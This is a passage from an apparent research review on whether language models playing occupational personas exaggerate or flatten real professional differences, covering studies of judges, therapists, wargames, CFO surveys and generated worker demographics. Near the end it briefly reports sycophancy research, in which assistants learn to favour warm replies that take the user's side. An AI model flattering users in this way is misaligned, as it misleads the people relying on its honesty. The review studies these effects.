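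Kratzke and colleagues use the norms only for orientation, since the human samples differ from the models in many ways. Their other results also give reason not to expect every departure to be an exaggeration. The religious personas had the largest effects, and nearly all of them scored lower on every dark trait than the plain "human". Kratzke and colleagues think that such a prompt activates ideas about how a believer ought to behave. "Teacher" and "nurse" may do something similar, because people expect both to be good.

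### A salesperson's manner

A role can also change how a model comes across in conversation, not only how it answers questionnaires. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 talked with another AI agent as a chat partner, an electronics shop salesperson or a customer in the shop. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2 on the Big Five traits from 1 to 5. When the prompt didn't specify a personality, GPT-5.2 seemed more conscientious and less open as a salesperson than as a chat partner.

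The customer differed from the chat partner in the same two ways, even though being a customer is not a job. Discussing a purchase probably makes anyone sound more purposeful and less exploratory. Part of what looks like a persona's occupational personality may therefore come from the situation. Real salespeople might show the same change at work, but Nagao and colleagues did not compare the model with them.

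The salesperson role also made different characters more alike. In some conversations, Nagao and colleagues told the model to be high in one of the five traits. When it played a salesperson, its overall profiles were similar whichever trait they had specified, except for neuroticism. A developer who wants a varied sales team may therefore find that the role weakens the effect of each character's description.

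In the comparison of role with instructed openness, role accounted for 42 percent of the variance in openness ratings. Among people, occupation accounts for 2 to 7 percent of the variance in the Big Five, but the two figures are not comparable. The variance among people includes all the ways colleagues differ, whereas the only other sources of variation in the experiment were a one-trait instruction and chance differences between 20 conversations with the same prompt.

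### The missing comparison

Searches of the preprint literature turned up no study that gave the same questionnaire both to models in many occupational roles and to people who do those jobs, though one may exist elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues had matched human data for only one profession. Obschonka and Fisch covered seven roles but had no human data. Reusens and colleagues had a judge model choose between labels such as "extrovert" and "introvert", which gives the direction of a difference but not its size. None of these studies measured, for any trait, the slope that would distinguish an exaggerated gap from a uniform shift.

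Matching real people's average trait scores would not be enough to show that a simulated profile is realistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a nine-item measure of depression. It matched each simulated patient with real people who had the same total score, then compared their answers item by item. The simulated answers differed from the human ones in a way that the distribution of total scores did not reveal. Similarly, a simulated nurse could have the same agreeableness score as real nurses but agree with a combination of statements that few of them would choose.

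## Does the caricature appear in what models write and decide?

Users ask a simulated nurse for advice about a rash or a prescription, and few give it a personality questionnaire. A persona with exaggerated questionnaire scores might still give ordinary replies. For example, Obschonka and Fisch's simulated entrepreneur and manager differed less when they had to invest money than when they rated statements about risk.

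### From questionnaires to conversations

Reusens and colleagues tested whether personas stay consistent across different kinds of writing. They used five models with publicly available weights and prompts that began "You are a character who is", followed by a persona. Six personas were occupations, one for each of Holland's types of work: a pilot, an economist, an actor, a nurse, a CEO and a sales assistant. Others had a mood, a political stance or a set of Big Five traits. The models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. GPT-4o then labelled the texts.

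Reusens and colleagues measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With k possible labels, and P(x) as the share of texts with label x,

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log k

If GPT-4o labelled nine out of ten texts as extraverted, the entropy would be 0.47. When GPT-4o gave no definite label, Reusens and colleagues counted the text towards every option, which raises the entropy.

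Naming an occupation produced a more consistent personality than naming the personality traits themselves. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the model treated as representative, the entropy of the personality labels was 0.15 with occupation prompts and 0.25 with trait prompts. Ministral 8B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that half of the trait prompts asked for an antagonistic character and half for a careless one, and the models did poorly at both. When given an occupation instead, a model can keep its agreeable, conscientious default.

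In Qwen, every occupational persona except the economist came out extraverted. A model playing one particular nurse should stay consistent. But members of a profession vary nearly as much as people in general, so a simulation of a hundred nurses should include many introverts.

In the chats, by contrast, the models expressed the characteristics in their prompts no more consistently than characteristics the prompts left out. The chat questions covered topics such as taste in music, and the personas seldom mentioned their work unless the question invited it. Consistency rose slightly when the conversation continued for another turn.

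A questionnaire or a sample essay will therefore probably show more of the role than users of a deployed assistant see. Someone chatting with a simulated teacher may mostly be talking to the default assistant, which would soften any caricature but also weaken the teacher's manner the developer wanted. But the result pools occupations with moods, politics and personality traits, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of characteristic are equally consistent. People also talk to a simulated nurse about health more than about music, which gives the role more chance to appear.

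An instruction about tone can affect a model's apparent personality more than its role does. Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and told it to speak emotionally or rationally. Across the whole experiment, style accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in how agreeable GPT-5.2 seemed, and role for 7 percent. For conscientiousness, the figures were 41 and 9 percent. An emotional style made the chat partner seem less conscientious, but not the salesperson or the customer.

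### Police officers in set situations

Questionnaire scores are also only a loose guide to a persona's choices. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) used situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask the respondent to choose a response. Psychologists wrote 20 police scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait, and a language model generated variations. Yost and colleagues then analysed four million choices by simulated police officers, mainly from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

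The personas' trait scores on this test correlated between 0.25 and 0.35 with their scores on a HEXACO questionnaire. Yost and colleagues consider this normal for two measures of personality, but even at 0.35, one score accounts for only 12 percent of the variance in the other. The scenario explained 38.9 percent of the variance in choices, and average differences between personas explained 3.8 percent. Yost and colleagues suspect that the remaining 57.3 percent is not just noise, which could mean that particular officers react differently to particular situations.

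The 3.8 percent does not measure the effect of the job, because every persona was a police officer. The study also can't show whether the model would stereotype police without being prompted to, because Yost and colleagues wrote stock characters into the prompts. They gave each officer an archetype, such as the "Tough Cop", the "Enforcer" or the work-shy "Avoider", along with demographic details and a scene inspired by a police memoir. The Avoider scored far below the norm on honesty-humility and extraversion, as its archetype would suggest. The main results don't compare the model's choices with those of real officers.

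Yost and colleagues also had people and models rate the scenarios for realism on a 5-point scale. A psychologist and a patrol officer gave them an average of 3.83, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 4.10, and GPT-4o mini gave 5.00. The models' higher ratings are a reason for caution about studies in which only a model judges the personas. Nagao and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against a second model. The two models' ratings of individual conversations correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness.

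### Judges and the law

Comparing a model with real practitioners can show whether it acts out a profession's public image, behaves like a general-purpose assistant or gets the work wrong. Judges are a good test because researchers have measured both what they do and what informed observers expect them to do.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied the precedent and legally irrelevant details that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and did not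 mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. GPT-4o decided much as law students do. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite US law schools followed the law and ignored sympathy, unlike the 31 judges.

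Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o therefore matched the professors' idea of a judge better than the actual judges' behavior. This is close to a caricature, but the law students followed precedent more closely than the judges did, so strict legalism does not set judges apart. The role prompt may not be the cause either, since GPT-4o might apply precedent just as strictly without being told to act as a judge.

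The human baseline is also less settled than one experiment suggests. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. This time they found no sign that sympathy affected them. The law's weak influence has now appeared in two experiments, but judges' response to a sympathetic party may depend on the case.

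AI models can be poor imitations of judges partly because they follow the rules better. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

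### Justices who are too polite

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) had models play individual US Supreme Court justices, who interrupt and challenge the lawyers arguing before them. Human annotators frequently described Gemini 2.5 Pro as too cooperative towards the lawyer. An exaggerated stern justice would have been too harsh, so the model's politeness looks more like an assistant's. The annotators often found Llama 3.3 70B more realistic in tone.

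Some models also captured differences between individual justices. GPT-4o asked a higher proportion of neutral questions when playing Chief Justice Roberts than when playing Justice Alito, which agrees with earlier research on their questioning styles. A model that reproduces a real difference like this is not stereotyping the justices, provided that it gets the size of the difference right.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, often confused which side the lawyer represented. This error made the justice less competent but no more like the popular idea of one, and a better model or a clearer prompt might fix it without changing the persona.

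*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives more examples of ordinary error, from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly when given relevant legal texts, but the models' written judgments were much worse. The examiners found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, and one judge remarked that a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An examiner can catch such errors by checking the judgment against the law. Exaggeration is harder to catch because each of a persona's answers may be acceptable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares many of them with what practitioners do.

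### Therapists who solve problems

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) told four models to "act as if you're a professional therapist". The models wrote replies within real therapy conversations and held whole sessions with simulated clients. Chiu and colleagues compared these with 259 human conversations that earlier researchers had labelled as high or low quality. All 259 conversations used motivational interviewing, in which the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change.

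A classifier sorted what the therapists said into 13 techniques. The table shows differences, in percentage points, in how often the therapists used six of them. "Normalising" means telling clients that their reaction is common, and "psychoeducation" means explaining a condition or a treatment. A dash means that Chiu and colleagues did not list the model as departing from the average in that direction.

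| Technique | High-quality minus low-quality human sessions | GPT-4 minus human average | GPT-3.5 minus human average | Llama 2 70B minus human average | Llama 2 13B minus human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | −9.2 | +31.9 | +23.1 | +19.9 | +8.5 |
| Normalising | −5.4 | +24.9 | +13.5 | – | +4.4 |
| Psychoeducation | −4.6 | +8.8 | +20.1 | +5.0 | – |
| Questions about experiences | +9.9 | −14.2 | −12.9 | – | −3.2 |
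| Questions about emotions | +3.2 | −9.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | – |
| Reflecting the client's emotions | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 |

The models offered solutions far too often. Low-quality human sessions had 4.6 points more problem-solving than the average human session, and GPT-4 exceeded that average by about seven times as much. When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 still exceeded the human average for problem-solving by 18.1 points. In the same situation, good human therapists reflected the client's emotions more often than poor ones did.

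Most of the models asked about feelings less often than real therapists did, although asking about feelings is part of the therapist stereotype. Their tendency to try to solve the client's problem is typical of a general-purpose assistant, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that it may come from training on human preferences. All four models reflected clients' strengths and needs more often than even the high-quality therapists did. This could come from exaggerating a therapist's warmth or from an assistant's habit of encouraging people.

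The words "professional therapist" had not been enough to make GPT-4 ask more questions and give less advice, but it did both when Chiu and colleagues asked for specific techniques. Its problem-solving fell from 47.6 to 26.5 percent, and its questions about experiences rose from 29.9 to 57.0 percent. GPT-3.5 also asked more questions, but its problem-solving barely fell, from 40.1 to 39.2 percent.

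All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The classifier was also far from perfect. It averaged 57.7 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 14.1 percent for random guessing. The conversations came from YouTube videos, which may differ from ordinary private sessions. Chiu and colleagues counted how often each technique appeared but did not judge how skilfully the therapist used it.

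### A crisis team without arguments

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six, with backgrounds drawn from those of the human players. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each configuration.

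GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not match the experts better. All three models responded to China's behaviour in the second move, as the experts did. Like the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no significant effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

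The remaining differences are too mixed to be a caricature of a hawk. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, and in the second move all three favoured a surge in defence production. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they simulated a discussion before deciding, so some of these differences may come from the set-up rather than from any idea of how a security official behaves.

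The simulated discussions were poor, with what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony" among the players. The main differences from the experts' choices persisted across variations in the instructions, including one that told the players to disagree more. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did. Such a description should matter much more than a job title, so the models seem to have made their default choices regardless of the role they were given. A single model wrote every player's lines, which may also have affected the results.

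The human experts had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds, but they too were playing a role, as members of the National Security Council. The comparison therefore shows how well the models matched experts in a game, and real officials in a crisis might behave differently from both.

### Finance chiefs and forecasters

Models come closest to practitioners when they play specific people and the prompt includes a lot of information about them. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used a quarterly survey in which chief financial officers rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025, they told GPT-5.4 to play that CFO on that date. The prompt described the company, set a cutoff for the information the model could use and, where possible, included the CFO's own earlier answers.

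The simulated CFOs averaged 56.6 and the real ones 60.1, so the simulated CFOs were more cautious by about 0.2 of the standard deviation among real CFOs. There is no sign here of an overconfident executive or a relentlessly positive assistant. GPT-5.4 also matched individual CFOs reasonably well, and its answers still helped to predict theirs after Graham and colleagues controlled for each person's previous answer. It predicted expected revenue growth less well.

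GPT-5.4 did worse on variety. Within a quarter, the standard deviation among its simulated CFOs averaged 75 percent of that among real CFOs. It was 90 percent for people whose earlier answers were in the prompt but only 26 percent for first-time respondents, even though each prompt described a different company. The simulated CFOs also moved together too much over time. Their quarterly average had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the real CFOs, perhaps because the model reacted to the same economic news in much the same way whichever company it was representing.

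Graham and colleagues describe a similar result from Hansen and colleagues (2025), who simulated participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll about the US economy. Hansen and colleagues built each persona from information they had collected by hand about a real forecaster, but they could not include that forecaster's past predictions because the survey's answers are anonymous. The simulated forecasts reproduced important features of the distribution of human forecasts, but in most of the quarters and variables reported, they clustered more tightly than the human ones.

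## Is the caricature learned from how professions are written about?

One explanation for exaggerated personas is that models learned them from how people write about work. Writers choose details that seem worth mentioning. A profile of a painter will describe the chaotic studio but not the tax return filed on time, and a novelist who needs an accountant for one scene will probably make him cautious. The result is reporting bias, a mismatch between how often something appears in text and how often it happens.

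A model trained to predict such text learns the associations in it. Words about passion and disorder become more likely after "painter", and words about care and routine become more likely after "accountant". If the prompt is only "You are an accountant", it contains none of the facts that distinguish one accountant from another, so these associations strongly influence the persona.

The exaggeration could come from the training text, if writers overstate the differences between jobs and the model reproduces them accurately. It could also come from the model, if the text is roughly right but the model gives too much weight to whatever sets a profession apart.

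### Overweighting what is distinctive

Economists have a formal theory of how people make that last mistake. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on representativeness. In their model, a person judging a group gives too much weight to the types that are more common in it than in a comparison group. The measure of how representative a type is of a group is a ratio:

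representativeness = P(type | group) / P(type | comparison group)

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this heuristic with red hair. About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, more than five times the worldwide share of under 2 percent. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people think of the Irish, although about nine in ten don't have it.

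The same reasoning applies to a personality trait. In the invented figures below, artists are more often high in openness than other people. The last column shows the believed shares, calculated by multiplying each of the artists' shares by its ratio and then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Openness | Artists | Others | Ratio | Artists' share × ratio | Believed share of artists |
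|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 13.3 | 12% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 0.90 | 40.5 | 35% |
| High | 35% | 20% | 1.75 | 61.3 | 53% |

In this example, fewer than half of real artists are high in openness, but most imagined ones are. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, real artists average 2.15 and other people 1.90, a gap of 0.25. Overweighting raises the artists' average to 2.42 and, if it also applies to the others, lowers theirs to 1.70. The gap is then 0.72, nearly three times the real one.

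This is an exaggerated gap, with a slope b of about 2.9. The other two departures from the human baseline are very small. The uniform shift, measured by the average of the two groups, is only 0.03, and the standard deviation among artists falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. If a model's artists are nearly identical, or if all its professionals are too agreeable, there must be another cause.

Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes formed in this way contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate real differences. GPT-4o mini's artist and accountant fit this account, since they differed in the same direction as real artists and finance managers but by more. The entrepreneur persona's extra extraversion does not, because human entrepreneurs and managers do not differ on that trait. Overweighting alone could not explain it, though a false belief in the training text could.

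The exaggeration also varies by trait. Real artists and finance managers differ about as much in conscientiousness as in neuroticism, but GPT-4o mini greatly exaggerated only the difference in conscientiousness. Yet the tormented artist is at least as familiar a stereotype as the disorganised one. Perhaps something else in the model limits how much neuroticism it expresses.

### A test with political parties

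Jeoung and colleagues tested the theory on language models directly, though with US political parties and not with professions. They took ten questions from a long-running US election survey, in which people place themselves on a scale for issues such as government health insurance. From these answers they calculated the average positions of Republicans (R) and Democrats (D). They then compared them with where six models, and people, placed the two parties on the same scales. Their equation for the Republican side can be rearranged as

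believed position = R + γ(R − D)

If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. If Republicans average 5, Democrats average 3 and γ is 0.5, the believed Republican position is 6.

People exaggerated, with an average γ of 0.44, and every model exaggerated more, from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 scored 0.89. Some of this exaggeration may not be error, because a party's official position can be more extreme than its average voter's. But people faced the same ambiguity, so it doesn't explain why the models scored higher. Scores varied widely between questions. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, five of the models again exaggerated, some only slightly, while Llama 3 8B understated the differences.

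The evidence that overweighting causes the exaggeration is weaker. If it does, beliefs should overshoot most on questions where the parties' most distinctive answers are most lopsided. Jeoung and colleagues estimated this effect for each party. For GPT-4, it was about zero for Republicans (−0.08) and positive for Democrats (3.37), but with a standard deviation of 6.60.

They also tried warning the models about the heuristic. On the election questions, this cut GPT-4's lopsidedness score on the most distinctive answer from 115 to 27, compared with 18 in the survey data. Asking for reasons reduced it to 33. The warning also helped the three other models with high scores, but it didn't help Llama 3 8B and made little difference to Qwen 2.5 72B. So GPT-4 may have learned a more moderate picture of the parties than its first answers suggest. However, a warning about stereotypes might make a model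 moderate any answer, including a correct one.

### Which jobs get written about

The explanation also requires that text misrepresent working life, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models invent characters for simulated group chats. Another model sorted the characters' jobs into the categories of an international classification, matching human labels in 83 of 100 cases checked. The researchers then compared the results with estimates of global employment in 2023 and with how often example job titles appear in Google's collection of digitised books.

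| Occupational group | Share of world employment | Share of job mentions in books | Share of characters invented by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | up to 13.5% |
| Elementary, farm, forestry and fishery workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

The jobs of the models' characters resemble the jobs mentioned in books much more than the jobs people hold worldwide. The worldwide comparison overstates the contrast, because English-speaking countries have far fewer farm workers and far more professionals than the world as a whole. But that difference can hardly explain why manual and farm workers make up less than 2 percent of the job mentions in books. Bian and colleagues also describe the link to training text as correlational.

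These figures measure which jobs appear in a model's output, not how it portrays them. A model could invent far too many doctors and still give each one a realistic personality. The comparison does show that the models' output can closely follow the frequencies in text, even when those frequencies poorly reflect the real world.

### Who does the job

Gender and race allow a stricter test, because official statistics record who works in each occupation. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to "Generate a profile for" workers in 41 US occupations, and collected more than 1.5 million profiles. The models described workers rather than playing them, but the study includes an analysis that studies of personality lack. It fits a curve to the models' shares and the official ones, to separate a uniform shift across occupations from an exaggerated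 gap between them.

| Group | Shift at the median occupation, in percentage points | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −6.1 | +0.17 |
| White workers | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Hispanic workers | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian workers | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Black workers | −10.8 | −0.89 |

A positive number in the last column means that the models exaggerate the differences between occupations. They do so for every group except Black workers, who are nearly absent from most occupations and appear mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. The direction of the shift for women is unclear. It is negative in the pooled analysis shown here, but when the models are fitted separately, it is between +6.9 and +10.7 points for three of them and −7.6 points for Gemini 2.5.

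Most of the gender exaggeration comes from a lack of variety. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99 percent of workers the same gender, and Gemini 89 percent.

This points to a rival explanation that doesn't require reporting bias. Suppose a model has learned, correctly, that women make up 60 percent of the people in one job and 40 percent in another. If it always picks the likelier gender, it will portray everyone in the first job as a woman and everyone in the second as a man. It will then exaggerate the gap between the jobs and understate the variation within each, even though its knowledge is accurate. The same could happen with a questionnaire if a model always gives the most common rating in a profession.

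Picking the likelier option can't explain everything either. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated workers were of the gender that is in the minority in reality, and in 20 of these the model made women the majority. Women are 23 percent of US chefs, but all four models generated mostly female chefs. Gemini made 85 percent of its software developers women, compared with 20 percent in the official figures. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute such reversals to AI developers' later efforts to make the models' output more diverse.

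Some of the racial results are stranger. The share of DeepSeek's librarians who were Asian was 82 percentage points above the official share, which can therefore be at most 18 percent. It is hard to see how writing about librarians would teach a model this. A general tendency to choose certain names for invented people seems at least as likely an explanation.

The evidence on pay is also mixed. The salaries the models gave put the occupations in roughly the right order, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.80. But in official figures for the occupations with enough data, men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women, while in three of the four models the typical gap was zero. The gender pay gap is written about so often that a model that simply amplified its training text should have widened it.

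An earlier study of health professions also found that models put too many women in jobs where men predominate. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, had four models write 500 short stories about each of three professions. The table shows the percentage of stories with a woman as the main character.

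| Profession | US census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 88 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Doctors | 39 | 50 | 84 | 68 | 79 |
| Surgeons | 18 | 36 | 80 | 64 | 59 |

The results for nurses look like a stereotype pushed to its limit, but exaggeration would also have made almost all the surgeons men, and every model did the opposite. The real gender gap between nurses and doctors is 49 points. GPT-3.5 nearly matched it, while the other three models understated it. GPT-4 understated it the most, with a gap of 14 points.

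Menz and colleagues also added personality words to the prompts. In every model, fewer than 12 percent of the doctors and surgeons described as "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" were women. At least 92 percent of nurses were women, whichever kind of description was used. The association between nursing and women was evidently strong enough to override the one between rudeness and men.

The distortions recur in models from four companies in three countries, so van der Linden and colleagues suspect a shared source, such as common training data. That is plausible, but all four models had also gone through post-training, and companies that train assistants for similar purposes may introduce similar distortions. The similarity between the models therefore does not show that the distortions come from the text they learned from.

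### Job titles without a role

If associations in text are responsible, a job title should affect a model's answers even when nobody asks it to play that job. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) includes such a case. In one experiment, a man and a woman have each carved up a pig, and "Person X" says the man is more likely to be a butcher. Other versions involve firefighters and construction workers. The respondent rates the remark from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The profession that varies is the one the remark is about, and Person X's own job is never mentioned.

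The choice of profession accounted for 66.1 percent of the variation in ranked ratings in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.1 percent in GPT-4o, but only 0.9 percent among people (ε² = .009). Neither model was playing a role, so the words "butcher" and "firefighter" were enough to change their judgements. Some oddities of role-prompted personas may likewise be reactions to a job title that have little to do with playing a role.

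The contrast is much less dramatic in points on the scale.

| Profession in the remark | People, average (SD) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average (SD) | GPT-4o, average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butcher | 3.48 (1.60) | 1.06 (0.14) | 2.85 (0.44) |
| Firefighter | 3.54 (1.62) | 2.39 (0.90) | 2.50 (0.35) |
| Construction worker | 3.82 (1.67) | 1.54 (0.31) | 3.58 (1.03) |

The averages span 0.34 points among people, 1.33 in Claude and 1.08 in GPT-4o. The models' ranges are three to four times as wide as the human one, but Claude's ε² is more than seventy times as large. Most of the difference comes from how little the models' answers vary between runs, which also inflated Obschonka and Fisch's values of d. A related measure, η², uses the ratings instead of their ranks, and is 0.8 percent for people, 49.8 percent for Claude and 30.5 percent for GPT-4o. If the models' averages stayed the same but their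 answers varied as much as people's, η² would fall to about 10 percent for Claude and 7 percent for GPT-4o.

Even the wider range depends on which professions are compared. In a separate experiment with the same rating scale, the remark was about a doctor, and the average rating dropped to 2.28 among people, 1.00 in Claude and 1.81 in GPT-4o. Once this prestigious profession is included, the averages across all four professions span 1.54 points among people, 1.39 in Claude and 1.77 in GPT-4o, so people react to the profession about as strongly as the models do.

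The models' reactions are also hard to trace to a common stereotype. Claude was harshest about the butcher remark and most lenient about the firefighter one, whereas among these three remarks GPT-4o was harshest about the firefighter one. When giving its own opinion, Claude agreed that the man was more likely to hold the job in 61 percent of firefighter cases and almost never in the others. GPT-4o never agreed for firefighters but agreed in 44 percent of cases for construction workers. People's agreement ranged from 36 to 42 percent. Two models trained on much the same public text should differ less than this if the text alone determined their answers.

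Occupational role prompts also change the values a model expresses. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models with publicly available weights ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as religion, trust and national pride. The prompts had the form "You are an average human being working as an accountant", with 234 occupations. The researchers placed the answers on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

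Most occupations were in a fairly small area of the map near Protestant Europe. Within that area, designers, therapists and community workers were furthest towards self-expression. Accountants, insurers and cybersecurity specialists were more secular and less concerned with self-expression, while police and military officers were nearer the middle of the map. Pastors moved sharply towards traditional values.

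This looks like a shared default plus occupational differences. Without survey answers from real accountants and police officers, we can't tell whether the differences are too large. Some must be at least partly right, since real pastors are surely more religious than real accountants. Which jobs came closest to a given region also varied between models, so one model's map may be weak evidence of what models learn from text in general.

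### What would count against the explanation

Base models offer the best test because they have had no post-training. If they showed differences between professions no larger than those among real people, but the assistants built from them exaggerated, the training text could not be the main cause. Post-training could not be the main cause if base models already exaggerated as much as the assistants.

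Searches turned up no published test of this kind for personality traits. The nearest is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which measured the expertise and reading level of models' text. In base models, mentioning a relevant occupation always raised both scores, so job titles carry strong associations before post-training begins. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, then considerably changed how expertise was distributed across professions. But writing more expertly when the prompt mentions a relevant job may be accurate, and the study doesn't show whether the increase is larger than it would be among people.

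An older result gives a reason to doubt that models learn the caricature from how professions are written about. Menz and colleagues cite research in which GPT-2, a 2019 base model trained only on text, depicted about 85 percent of nurses and 45 percent of doctors as women. That 40-point gap is slightly smaller than the 49-point gap in the census, so the model did not exaggerate one of the best-known occupational stereotypes. They caution that the earlier studies used a narrower range of prompts, and two professions are far too few to fit a slope.

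A proper test would have a base model continue a document, such as a completed personality questionnaire with the respondent's occupation at the top. Researchers could record the probability the model gives to each of the five ratings, not just the rating it produces. This would distinguish exaggeration caused by a distorted picture of the profession from exaggeration caused by always picking the most likely answer. If the model had learned how nurses vary, its probabilities would be spread across the ratings much as real nurses' answers are.

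The explanation also predicts where models should go wrong. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) proposes that models should be more accurate where human stereotypes are more accurate, and suggests comparing beliefs about gender, which are fairly accurate, with beliefs about national character, which are not. For professions, the test would need the public's beliefs about the personalities of people in each job, as well as those people's own personality scores. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) combined similar data for gender, matching labour statistics for 106 occupations with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. If a model learned about professions from text, similar data on personality should show it making the same mistakes as the public. If its errors were unrelated to what people believe about nurses or accountants,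 they would be unlikely to come from how people write about those jobs.

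## Does training for helpfulness make every professional agreeable?

The simulated Supreme Court justices were too cooperative, the therapists too quick to solve problems, and the teachers too calm and honest. These different personas all resemble the same polite adviser, and what people write about their professions doesn't easily explain why. Post-training could explain the resemblance, because it teaches the model to be one particular character.

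In post-training, a second model scores the assistant's replies. It learns to do this from people's choices between pairs of replies. If people prefer warm, composed replies that take their side, the assistant learns to write them. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in five leading assistants and traced it to such preferences.

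An idealised version of this training rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The new probability of a reply y is then

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose that half of a simulated nurse's replies and 30 percent of a simulated trial lawyer's would originally have been warm, and that warmth earns an extra reward of 2β. Training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e², or about 7.4. The nurse is now warm 88 percent of the time and the lawyer 76 percent. Both are warmer, and the gap between them has narrowed from 20 points to 12.

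The example assumes that people reward warmth equally in every role, but they might well prefer a brusque lawyer if they asked for one. Even so, if most training conversations are ordinary requests to an assistant, the model gets far more practice at being warm than at being brusque.

Post-training may strengthen habits that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model already had some heads that carry a stated opinion. After instruction tuning, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

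### Before and after instruction tuning

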